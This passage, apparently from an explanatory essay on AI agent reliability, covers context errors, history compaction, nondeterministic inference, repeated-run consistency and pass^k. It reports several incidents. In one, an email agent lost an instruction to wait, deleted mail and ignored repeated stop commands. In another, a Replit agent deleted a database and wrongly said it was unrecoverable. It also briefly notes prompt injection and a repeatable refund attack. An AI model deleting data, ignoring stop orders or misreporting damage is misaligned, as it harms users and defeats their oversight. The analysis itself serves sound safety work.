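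The results are more useful for separating chance from consistent error. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the models took their most likely action each time. On roughly a third of these snapshots, that action was unfaithful to the context, which random sampling can't explain. Running the agent again or taking a vote across several runs would probably have produced many of the same errors. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for conversation is partly responsible, since filling gaps smoothly makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to but can lead an agent to click buttons that don't exist.

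DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before answering, did much better than the company's chat model when the history contained errors or the instructions were faulty. It did worse than the chat model when it lacked the information to answer a question. Both models' figures are incomplete because some snapshots were too long for them. More reasoning seems to help a model find evidence in the context, but it may only produce a more elaborate guess when the evidence is missing.

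### Shortening the history

Codex sends the whole history with every call to the model. If each round adds *m* tokens, then *n* rounds send

m + 2m + … + nm = mn(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens a round, a hundred rounds come to about five million tokens, although the last context contains only 100,000. To keep the cost down, the server reuses its earlier calculations for any part of the context that hasn't changed, which works only if the old context is exactly the beginning of the new one. Codex therefore avoids editing its history. If the user changes the permissions halfway through, for example, the harness adds a new message at the end and leaves the old one in place.

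As a result, an outdated observation stays in the context. In the refund example, the first lookup shows no refund and a second shows one. Both results are in the context, and the model has to use the later one.

The history can't grow forever, because the context has a maximum length. Once the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary of the conversation, which became the new context. Codex now does this automatically through OpenAI's server. The server's response includes an encrypted item that is supposed to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Because the item is encrypted, the user can't read it to check whether a particular instruction has survived.

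In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had an instruction lost this way while using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and had access to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent had been working well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction disappeared.

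The agent then began clearing out her email. Yue asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept going. A comment in one of its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". In her first post, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

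Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. ForkLog describes an indiscriminate clearing of the inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The cause isn't completely certain either. Someone suggested that standing instructions to be proactive had encouraged the agent. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had already removed all the instructions of that kind she could find, but might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out.

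Compaction also doesn't explain the ignored messages, which she sent after the deletions had started. The harness may have held them until the run ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The first problem calls for a stop button that interrupts the harness directly, which would also work in the second case.

The test inbox gave Yue good evidence about everything except compaction, the step that failed. The risk came from the length of the history, and a small inbox never fills the context, so even a hundred perfect test runs would not have revealed it. Chance may also have played a part, because compaction uses a model and another summary of the same history might have kept the instruction.

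Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* attributes the failure to where the instruction was. Yue had given it in the chat, where compaction is liable to remove anything sooner or later. The agent said afterwards that it would record her request as a permanent rule. If the harness adds such a rule to every context, compaction cannot remove it, but the model may still fail to follow it.

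Codex's sandbox offers firmer protection. The model's context includes a description of the sandbox, but the limits are enforced when a command runs. If compaction removed the description, the model might try to write to a forbidden folder, but the attempt would still fail. An email agent could have the same kind of protection if its account permissions let it read and label messages but not delete them.

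### Stopping too early or too late

In Bolin's example, the agent ends with a message that it has added a diagram explaining the client/server architecture. The loop doesn't require a check that the diagram exists, so an agent that wrongly treats its work as finished will stop with much the same message.

The final message can also overstate the damage. In the same month as the Gemini CLI loss, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and told him it couldn't be restored. According to Slashdot's account, Lemkin then tried the rollback feature, and it worked. Someone who had believed the agent might have given up or, worse, started rebuilding over recoverable data. Finding out whether an action can be undone requires checking the system that holds the backups.

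Other agents don't stop when they should. When a goal was impossible, for example because a form lacked the field the user wanted to fill in, some of the models in MIRAGE-Bench kept looking for what was missing, without inventing it or reporting the problem. Zhang and colleagues scored this as incomplete behaviour, halfway between a faithful action and an unfaithful one. In a read-only search, it wastes money. The Cursor agent that wiped a drive also went on too long, since it had already finished moving the folder when it began to tidy up.

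A harness can limit the number of rounds, as in the 2022 experiments. The limit guarantees that the loop ends, but it may end with a task only partly done. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer and then record the refund in the order database. If it reaches the limit between the two calls, the refund is paid but not recorded, so the next agent to look up the order may well pay it again. A limit is safer if the harness can identify which actions belong together.

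### Planning every step in advance

Many of these failures occur because the model makes a new decision in every round. An alternative is to have it write the complete plan first and let the harness carry it out. In the notation of the ReAct experiments, the usual loop draws each action from

π(aₜ | cₜ)

where the context cₜ includes every observation so far. A plan-then-execute agent draws the whole sequence at once from

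π(a₁, …, aₙ | c₁)

before it has seen the result of any action.

Fixing the plan in advance removes some sources of variation. Search results that arrive in a different order can't change which steps the agent takes, and an instruction hidden in a web page can't add a step, though it could still affect one that copies text from the page, such as a message to a customer. A person can also read the whole plan before anything happens, which is impossible when the agent chooses each step only after seeing the result of the last. Planning further ahead may also prevent repetitive loops. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Gemini-3-Flash repeated far fewer calls when it planned further ahead.

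But the model also samples the plan, so plans can vary between runs. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent decisions and takes its usual option 98 percent of the time at each one. It will take the usual option at all 20 in only about 67 percent of runs (0.98²⁰), whether it makes those decisions while acting or while writing a plan. Planning in advance removes the variation that comes from observations, but a business that also wants to remove the variation between plans has to save one plan and reuse it.

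A fixed plan also does badly when something unexpected happens, such as the ambiguous name in the High Plains search. An agent following a refund plan of a lookup and then a payment will pay even if the lookup shows an earlier refund, unless the plan's writer anticipated that case.

The loop gives a model new information after each step, but the model can fail to use it. Gupta's agent proposed creating a folder and moving the files, then did both in that order without reacting to the new information, just as an agent following a fixed plan would have.

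Several designs fall between the two extremes. Codex has a tool for updating its plan, so the model can write down its intended steps and revise them as results come in. This keeps the loop's flexibility, but also most of its variation between runs. A stricter design would attach a condition to each risky step and have the harness check it. For example, the harness would allow the files to be moved only if the folder exists, or a payment only if a lookup made within the last minute shows no refund. It would apply the same check on every run, regardless of the model's reasoning.

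If the shop saves a plan like that to handle ordinary refunds, the agent becomes about as easy to test as a payroll program, and about as rigid. A customer who wants to return two of the five items in her order will need either a person or an agent that can still change its plan.

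## One prompt sent a thousand times: why identical inputs give different outputs

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The temperature was zero, so the decoder took the most likely token at every step, which ought to produce a thousand identical texts. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

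All the texts were identical for their first 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 texts later diverged from one another too. The engineers then changed the computation so that it no longer depended on how many requests the server was processing at once. After that, all thousand texts were identical.

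The experiment involved no tools, no live data and no deliberate randomness. An agent usually has all three.

### Deliberate randomness

Outside such experiments, much of the variation in a model's text is intentional, because the decoder samples. The formula that turns each token's score zᵢ into a probability pᵢ is known as softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole list. With only two candidate tokens, the probabilities depend only on T and the gap between the scores. A token that scores 2 below the other has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2 / T)), which is about 12 percent at temperature 1 and 2 percent at 0.5. In the refund example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of an order lookup from 64 to 87 percent and cuts the chance of escalation from 20 to 9 percent. The formula would divide by zero at temperature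 zero, so the software normally takes the highest-scoring token at that setting.

Changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable. A low temperature therefore reduces a model's occasional odd choices, but it also makes the model more likely to choose the most probable token when that token is wrong.

Sampling can be repeated because the decoder gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. To pick a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and takes the token whose segment contains the next number. In the refund example, a number below 0.64 selects the lookup and one between 0.64 and 0.84 selects escalation. The same seed gives the same numbers, and therefore the same tokens if the probabilities are unchanged.

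Users of hosted models may not have these controls. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets. Some companies accept a seed but, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, may promise only to try to repeat the result, because the systems behind the model can change.

### Sums that depend on their order

Even without sampling, the scores can change. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234 and stores 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1230 gives 1238, which it stores as 1240.

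Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In another test, a program took eight numbers that should add up to zero, then shuffled and summed them ten thousand times. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A model calculates a token's score using a huge number of additions, and changing their order can alter the score slightly. Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a language model generates text, this order doesn't depend on which parts of the calculation the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. A GPU works on many parts at once, and some programs do add the results in whatever order they finish, which is a popular explanation for the changes in score. In one of their tests, the lab repeated a matrix multiplication, the most common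 step in running a model, a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

They attribute the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together because this is much more efficient, and the size of the batch rises and falls with demand. Each GPU routine, known as a kernel, divides up its work to suit the batch. If there are many requests, each of the GPU's cores can add up one long sum from start to finish. If there are only a few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add the partial results at the end. Splitting a sum changes how its numbers are grouped, as in the example with the two 4s.

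A customer who writes to the shop at noon may therefore get slightly different scores from one who sends the same words at three in the morning. This can happen even if the server is deterministic, always giving the same results for the same batch, because the customer has no control over which other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch.

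The differences in scores are usually too small to change which token scores highest. But when the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. A decoder at temperature zero then picks the other token, and every later token is based on different text.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how such a change spreads. They ran 350 prompts one at a time and again on a busy server, and compared the outputs token by token. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they hardly ever lined up again. (This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, since adding one word shifts everything after it.)

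Most of these changes don't affect the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 of them, but the final answer changed on only 33. If a shop's agent changed its decisions at a similar rate, server load would still determine whether some customers got a refund.

### Work the server has saved

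Outputs can also vary because the system reuses earlier calculations to avoid reprocessing an agent's long history. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tool-use tasks, using small models that run on a single GPU. The researchers set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and sent one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results.

With reuse turned off, every repeated run matched the first in every token. Turning it on changed the agent's trajectory in 36 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the model and how its weights were stored. This is probably because the server originally processed the earlier output one token at a time, while a fresh calculation processes many tokens together and adds numbers in a different order.

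The results also varied between runs when reuse was on for both, because the first run left saved work behind for the second. Restoring the saved work to the same condition before each run eliminated the variation. The request and the server's memory together determined the output, so a user who sent the same request twice could get different results.

The experiment also recorded how close the top two tokens were each time the decoder picked a token. The table covers one of the models up to the first change in each task.

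| Gap between the top two scores | Tokens | Changed when the server reused work |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 42 | 19 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Almost 90% of the tokens had a gap above 3 and never changed. But each task involved about ten calls to the model and many tokens, so at least one token was likely to have a small gap. Storing this model's weights in four bits each, a common way to save memory, also made changes about twice as frequent as with 16 bits.

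The models solved too few of the tool-use tasks to show whether these changes affected success. On 500 mathematics problems, reusing work turned nine wrong answers right and three right answers wrong, a net gain of six that could easily be chance.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at token probabilities instead of the text. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside a varying mix of other prompts, with four models and four kinds of processor. The scores moved by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities moved noticeably only if they were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

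This follows from the softmax formula. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a probability of 50 percent, and raising one score by 0.1 takes that token to 52.5 percent. If the token starts at 99 percent, the same increase adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how vulnerable an output is.

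A shop might use this to send a case to a person when payment and escalation are almost equally likely. But checking only the tool call would miss a close choice made earlier in the model's text. Once the model has written that the order qualifies, it may give the refund call a probability near 100 percent, even if "qualifies" was only slightly more likely than "doesn't".

### The price of identical output

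Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up some GPU optimizations. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated a thousand short texts in 26 seconds with the ordinary software. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after the engineers improved one component. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

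Gond and colleagues objected that one user's request for deterministic output slows everyone on the server. Their server produced 845 tokens a second with ten ordinary requests in progress, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. But if the eleventh required deterministic output, throughput fell to about 415, because SGLang ran the whole batch through the slower kernels.

LLM-42 instead generates text the fast way, then checks it for users who need deterministic output. The server replays the new tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a replayed token differs from the original, the server discards the original from that point on and continues from the corrected text. This brought the speed with one deterministic request back up to 911 tokens a second. The server can safely discard tokens because it holds them back until it has checked them,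 so no tool has acted on them yet.

Other systems reduce the overhead. *MarginGate* (2026) replays tokens only when the leading scores are close. *CoRun* (2026) fills each batch to a fixed size so that the ordinary kernels keep the same order of addition.

The most recent results suggest that the slowdown from making outputs repeatable is becoming small. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that load often affects the output only because the server chooses among kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, makes these choices in advance. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and another serving program, vLLM. But Detent's settings have to suit the traffic. In one test, the server ran more than four times slower with settings chosen for a different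 kind of work than with the right ones.

Speed is therefore no longer a strong argument against determinism for a company that runs its own model. But Xin and colleagues promise identical output only for the same model on the same installation with the same settings. A company that rents its model can't hold those things fixed and may not be told when they change.

### Beyond the model

Even on a deterministic server, the refund agent could behave differently tomorrow. Hydari and Iqbal divide the sources of variation into layers. The table applies these layers to the refund agent and lists the controls that would work at each one.

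| Layer | What might differ | Does a fixed seed help? | Does a recording help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The draw selects escalation instead of a lookup | Yes, if the probabilities are the same | Yes, by supplying the original text |
| Model and server | Load, saved work or a new model version changes the scores | No | Yes, by supplying the original text |
| Context assembly | A search returns last year's refund policy | No | Yes, if the harness saved the full context |
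| Parsing and control | A slow reply makes the harness try again | No | Partly, if the harness version and timing are also the same |
| Tools and live data | The order now shows an earlier refund | No | Yes, by supplying the original results |
| Business outcome | The customer receives 80 dollars instead of 40 | No | No |

A seed therefore controls only the top row. Developers who set one and still see different behaviour may blame the model, when the cause is a changed web page or a search that returned its results in a new order.

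A recording of an agent's run can be used in three ways. Someone can read it to find out what happened. The harness can also run again with the recorded model outputs and tool results in place of live ones, which is useful for testing the harness itself. Such a replay moves no money as long as the payment tool only returns its old confirmation. The third option is to call the model again with the recorded context, which tests what it would do now. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents, supports the first two but does not guarantee an exact replay of calls to a hosted model. Hosted models change over time, so the same prompt sent a month later may go to a different version of the model.

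A fresh call can also lead the agent to take an action that isn't in the recording. If it originally looked up order A173 and now asks for the customer's other orders, the recording contains no result for that request. The developer then has to stop the replay, invent a result or connect a live database, and only stopping leaves the rest of the comparison intact.

Measuring consistency also requires deciding what counts as the same behaviour. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes an agent that reached the same final decision on every run in 84 percent of cases but called its tools in the same order in only 26 percent. An auditor who cares only about the decision would be fairly satisfied, but one who has to confirm that the agent checked the customer's identity before paying would also need to look at the tool calls.

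### Would a deterministic agent be safe?

Determinism is most useful after something has gone wrong. If an engineer can reproduce a mistaken refund exactly, she can change one line of the policy, run the case again and see whether that line mattered. Without determinism, the second result might differ by chance, and she would need many runs of each version to tell. An auditor with access to the same installation could also rerun a request to confirm that the model produced the output in the log.

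But a working agent rarely receives exactly the same input twice, since customers word their requests differently and the context contains new order numbers and dates. Testing one message a thousand times on a deterministic server gives no more information than testing it once, and doesn't show how the agent will handle the next customer's message.

A simplified calculation shows that determinism and temperature have different effects. Suppose a thousand customers write in, and for each message the model gives the wrong action a probability of 2 percent. An agent that samples will make about 20 mistakes. With fixed seeds it will still make about 20, but it will repeat the same ones whenever someone reruns the messages. It avoids them only if it takes the top choice every time, as it does at temperature zero.

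If the customers are instead returning part of an order, and the model assigns the wrong action a 60 percent probability, sampling produces about 600 mistakes in a thousand runs, while always taking the most likely action produces a thousand. Temperature zero reduces errors when the model's most likely action is right and increases them when it is wrong. Determinism alone does not change the expected number of errors.

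A model that gives the same answer every time is not necessarily more accurate. When Xin and colleagues made their two models deterministic, accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed at about 94 percent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) summarises a set of financial tasks in which the smaller models gave almost perfectly consistent answers but were right only 20 to 42 percent of the time.

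Determinism also doesn't remove the sensitivity to rewording that Rabanser and colleagues found in many models. "My parcel arrived broken" and "The parcel I got was broken" are different inputs, and a batch-invariant kernel doesn't ensure that they produce the same output. A shop that wants to treat customers with equal claims equally should test many phrasings of each claim.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that making models deterministic does harm. In their view, a model's knowledge lies in its whole range of possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides both its abilities and its uncertainty. They tested 17 models on language tasks and on reworded versions of them. A Claude model kept 79 to 82 percent of its original accuracy on the reworded tasks when it gave one answer at temperature zero, and 85 to 91 percent when they took the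 majority of ten sampled answers.

These results support sampling and voting, but they aren't evidence against determinism. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, and it would give much the same result on a server that could repeat every sample. Some servers can do this. SGLang accepts a seed for each request, and Xin and colleagues repeated 512 sampled outputs exactly at temperature 1, even with different batches. Ten samples, with a recorded seed for each, would keep the variety that Joshi and colleagues value and still produce the same vote on every rerun. They accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing, and object mainly to making them the norm.

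Their argument about rare harms is stronger. If an agent that samples has a 1 percent chance of issuing a refund to the wrong person, a single test at temperature zero will almost certainly miss the error. A hundred sampled runs have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such refund (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A seed is useful here too, because a tester who finds a bad run can repeat it while looking for the cause.

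Joshi and colleagues also point out that determinism makes an attack reliable. Someone who finds wording that gets an undeserved refund from a deterministic agent can use it again, as long as the rest of the context stays the same. With an agent that samples, the same message might work only one time in fifty, but a patient attacker can keep sending it. A rule in the payment system that refuses any refund without a matching return would block both attacks, whatever the model wrote.

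## Thousands of repeated agent runs: how far behaviour varies and what the variation predicts

Companies that rent their models usually can't make them deterministic, so their agents vary from run to run. Several researchers have therefore repeated the same tasks many times to find out how much agents vary and whether the variation predicts mistakes.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Aman Mehta gave a ReAct agent 200 questions from HotpotQA, a question set also used in the 2022 experiments. The agent answered each question ten times with each of four models at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of which contained the relevant facts. The agent could search for titles, retrieve the text under a title, or finish with an answer.

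### Ten runs of one question

Ten runs of a question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences on average, depending on the model. Mehta counted a question as consistent for a model if the ten runs produced at most two different sequences, and inconsistent if they produced four or more. The last three columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sequences per ten runs | All questions | Consistent questions | Inconsistent questions |
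|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5 | 86.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6 | 85.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7 | 82.3 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2 | 86.5 | 41.2 |

Question difficulty could explain this pattern, since hard questions might cause both inconsistent runs and wrong answers. Mehta therefore rated each question's difficulty by how often all four models got it right, then compared questions of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easy questions, three models were still more accurate on the consistent ones, Gemini by 16.5 points, Llama by 11.2 and GPT-5 by 6.8. Claude showed no such gap, but it got more than 90 percent of both kinds right, so there was little room for a difference. Among the 32 questions of medium difficulty, all four models did better on the consistent ones, though some of these groups contained only six questions.

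Difficulty therefore explains much of the gap but apparently not all of it. The difficulty rating includes each model's own results, so adjusting for it may remove some of the real effect.

On the 36 hard questions, three of the four models showed the opposite pattern, with lower accuracy on the questions where they behaved consistently. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard question, its majority answer was marked wrong. One person judged that the marking was at fault in about 30 percent of those 52 cases. It rejected "Pasek and Paul", for example, because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". In the rest, the model had repeatedly reached a wrong answer. Under a more lenient marking rule, accuracy was again higher on the consistent questions.

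The models also differed in how soon their runs diverged. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 72 percent of the time on questions where its runs diverged early and 86 percent where they diverged later. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the rest of the run.

Early agreement nevertheless predicts failure poorly. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Agreement at the second step scored between 0.49 and 0.60 across the four models, while the best measure of variation over complete runs scored between 0.62 and 0.78.

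The variation also affects comparisons between models. When Mehta ranked the four models using one randomly chosen run per question, the order differed from the ranking by ten-run averages 29 percent of the time. A company that compares similar models using one run per task could easily choose the wrong one.

### Voting and abstaining

A system with repeated runs can take the majority answer, or it can answer only when all the runs agree and leave the remaining questions to a person. Mehta simulated both methods by drawing samples of three from the recorded runs. The figures are percentages.

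| Model | One run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions answered when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting added between 0.1 and 2 points. Mehta contrasts this with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier research on models that answered arithmetic and common-sense questions without tools.

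A little algebra shows how voting can do so little. Suppose an agent answers a particular question correctly with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of three runs is then correct with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Voting raises the chance of a correct answer to about 0.90 if *p* is 0.8, but lowers it to about 0.10 if *p* is 0.2. If the agent is always right or always wrong, voting changes nothing. Voting helps only on questions where the agent is usually right but sometimes wrong. Mehta's explanation is that an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, commits an agent to a wrong path, and that many runs make the same early mistake.

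Answering only when repeated runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left other questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, a single Claude run gets 18 or 19 wrong. With the agreement rule, Claude answers 62 and gets 7 or 8 of those wrong. Withholding 38 answers at random would have left about 11 errors, so disagreement identifies questions that Claude is more likely to get wrong. But the rule also withholds about 27 answers that a single run would have got right.

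For Gemini, the rule was hardly better than withholding questions at random. Its three runs agreed more often than any other model's, but when they agreed, they were wrong 27 percent of the time. The number of different action sequences predicted Gemini's errors quite well, so it seems to have often reached the same wrong answer through different actions. A rule that compared actions as well as answers might have worked better.

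### The same tools with different arguments

Mehta's agent could only look things up, but Yagubyan studied agents that could also send emails, create calendar events and write notes, all with simulated tools. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs at temperature 1. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs started with the model.

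Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. For tool order, he counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided the count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. For arguments, he divided the number of values the two runs shared at a step by the number of distinct values in both runs combined at that step. The average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments.

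When agents called tools in a similar order across runs (similarity of at least 0.9), they completed the task 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when the order varied more. The similarity of the arguments they passed to the tools correlated only weakly with success (0.12), and that correlation could easily have been chance. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

This is reasonable for the wording of a search, but not for an amount, a recipient or a path to delete. Suppose two runs of the refund agent both call `issue_refund` for order A173, one for 40 dollars and the other for 400. They share one of three distinct values, so their similarity is 0.33. The similarity is also 0.33 if two runs agree on the order and differ only in how they word the reason, such as "arrived broken" and "damaged in the post".

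The choice of tasks also made variation look harmless, because none of the ten tools could make a payment or delete anything. Where an argument mattered, the marking usually checked it. In one task, the agent had to send the email to Alice's address and mention 3pm, but could word the rest as it liked. The weak correlation therefore suggests that most of the variation was in details that didn't matter, and doesn't show that variation in the important ones is safe. The Cursor agent that wiped a drive had chosen a suitable command for removing a folder, but gave it a faulty argument that caused the damage.

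Yagubyan found that 60 percent of divergences began in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring agents by comparing only their first two tool calls with a reference run. This would take little computation, but it would often miss the calls with the most serious effects. In one task, the agent has to find an email, check the calendar, look up a meeting's attendees and then send them reminders. The monitor would have stopped checking before the agent chose any recipients.

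Yagubyan also found that argument similarity was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones, a larger difference than the choice of model made. The leaderboard of CAR-bench, another test of agents, shows a similar drop, with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding on all three runs in 80 percent of the basic tasks but only 46 percent of those that required it to resolve an ambiguity. A company may therefore get more consistent behaviour by writing clearer instructions than by changing models.

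### Comparing runs in the same situation

Comparing runs step by step can also mislead once the runs have diverged, because their later steps may respond to different situations. If one refund agent has already found an earlier refund and another hasn't looked for one yet, they should do different things next.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, compare actions only where runs have reached the same situation. They define a situation by the condition of the environment and what the agent has learned or done so far. They combine ten runs of a task into a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are actions. The agreement at a point is the share of pairs of runs in which both took the same action there with the same arguments.

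In one household game, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of the ten runs started by looking around, and five went straight to the first countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 match, so the agreement at that point is 0.44. All ten runs later arrived at the second countertop and took identical actions from there on, which gives an agreement of 1. A count of complete action sequences would not have shown that the runs varied only in how they searched.

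Ma and colleagues tested their measure with three models on three benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop. The overall score, which gives more weight to situations that more runs reached, predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811. Yagubyan's two measures scored 0.729 for arguments and 0.674 for tool order, so arguments predicted success better than tool order this time.

Whether including arguments helps may depend on the tools. In ALFWorld, "go to" made up between 41 and 60 percent of all steps, and the name is not very informative without the destination. AppWorld, the third benchmark, has hundreds of specific commands, and Ma and colleagues' measure did slightly better there when it ignored arguments. A payment tool is more like "go to", because the recipient and amount appear only in its arguments.

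An agent can also state how confident it is, but studies disagree on how well this predicts failure. In Mehta's experiments, the models' ratings were close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55. In Ma and colleagues' tests, stated confidence scored 0.769, better than every consistency measure except their own. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording to ask for the ratings, so a company would have to test stated confidence on its own agent before relying on it.

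All the measures performed poorly on WebShop, the simulated store. Runs there follow much the same steps of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying, whether or not the product is the right one. On some tasks, the agents never succeeded but still behaved very consistently. Ma and colleagues warn against relying on consistency alone to authorise consequential actions. A shopping agent could, for example, choose the same wrong product ten times.

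### Succeeding every time

None of these measures requires knowing whether the runs succeeded. A tester who does know can use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of *k* independent runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for customer-service agents. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p*,

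pass^k = *p*^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. If *p* is 0.8, eight runs give a pass^8 of 17 percent and a pass@8 of more than 99.99 percent. The second figure is useful to a programmer who can test eight attempts at a piece of code and throw away the failures, but not to a customer who gets only one attempt.

Testers have to estimate both values from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62 percent.

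In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change orders or flight bookings in a database. To succeed, it has to leave the database in the correct state and give the customer any information the task requires. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61 percent of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was just under 25 percent. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's words. The result therefore partly measures how well the agent handled the same request in eight different conversations.

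Those scores are out of date, but they show why an average success rate can't be converted directly into pass^k. If GPT-4o had had a 60 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent. The actual figure was about 15 times higher because failures clustered on particular tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and 20 percent of the time on the other half also averages 60 percent, but its pass^8 is about 50 percent, nearly all of it from the easy half.

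Yao and colleagues also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In 55 percent of them, the agent had used a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. It usually chose the right kind of tool call, which is another reason to think the arguments matter.

Newer models show the same clustering. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has figures for more recent models, but on questions rather than agent tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows what pass^k would have been if every task had been equally hard for the model.

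| Test | Model | One run | All runs | All runs, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2 | Under 25 (8 runs) | 2 |
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 (20 runs) | 0.03 |
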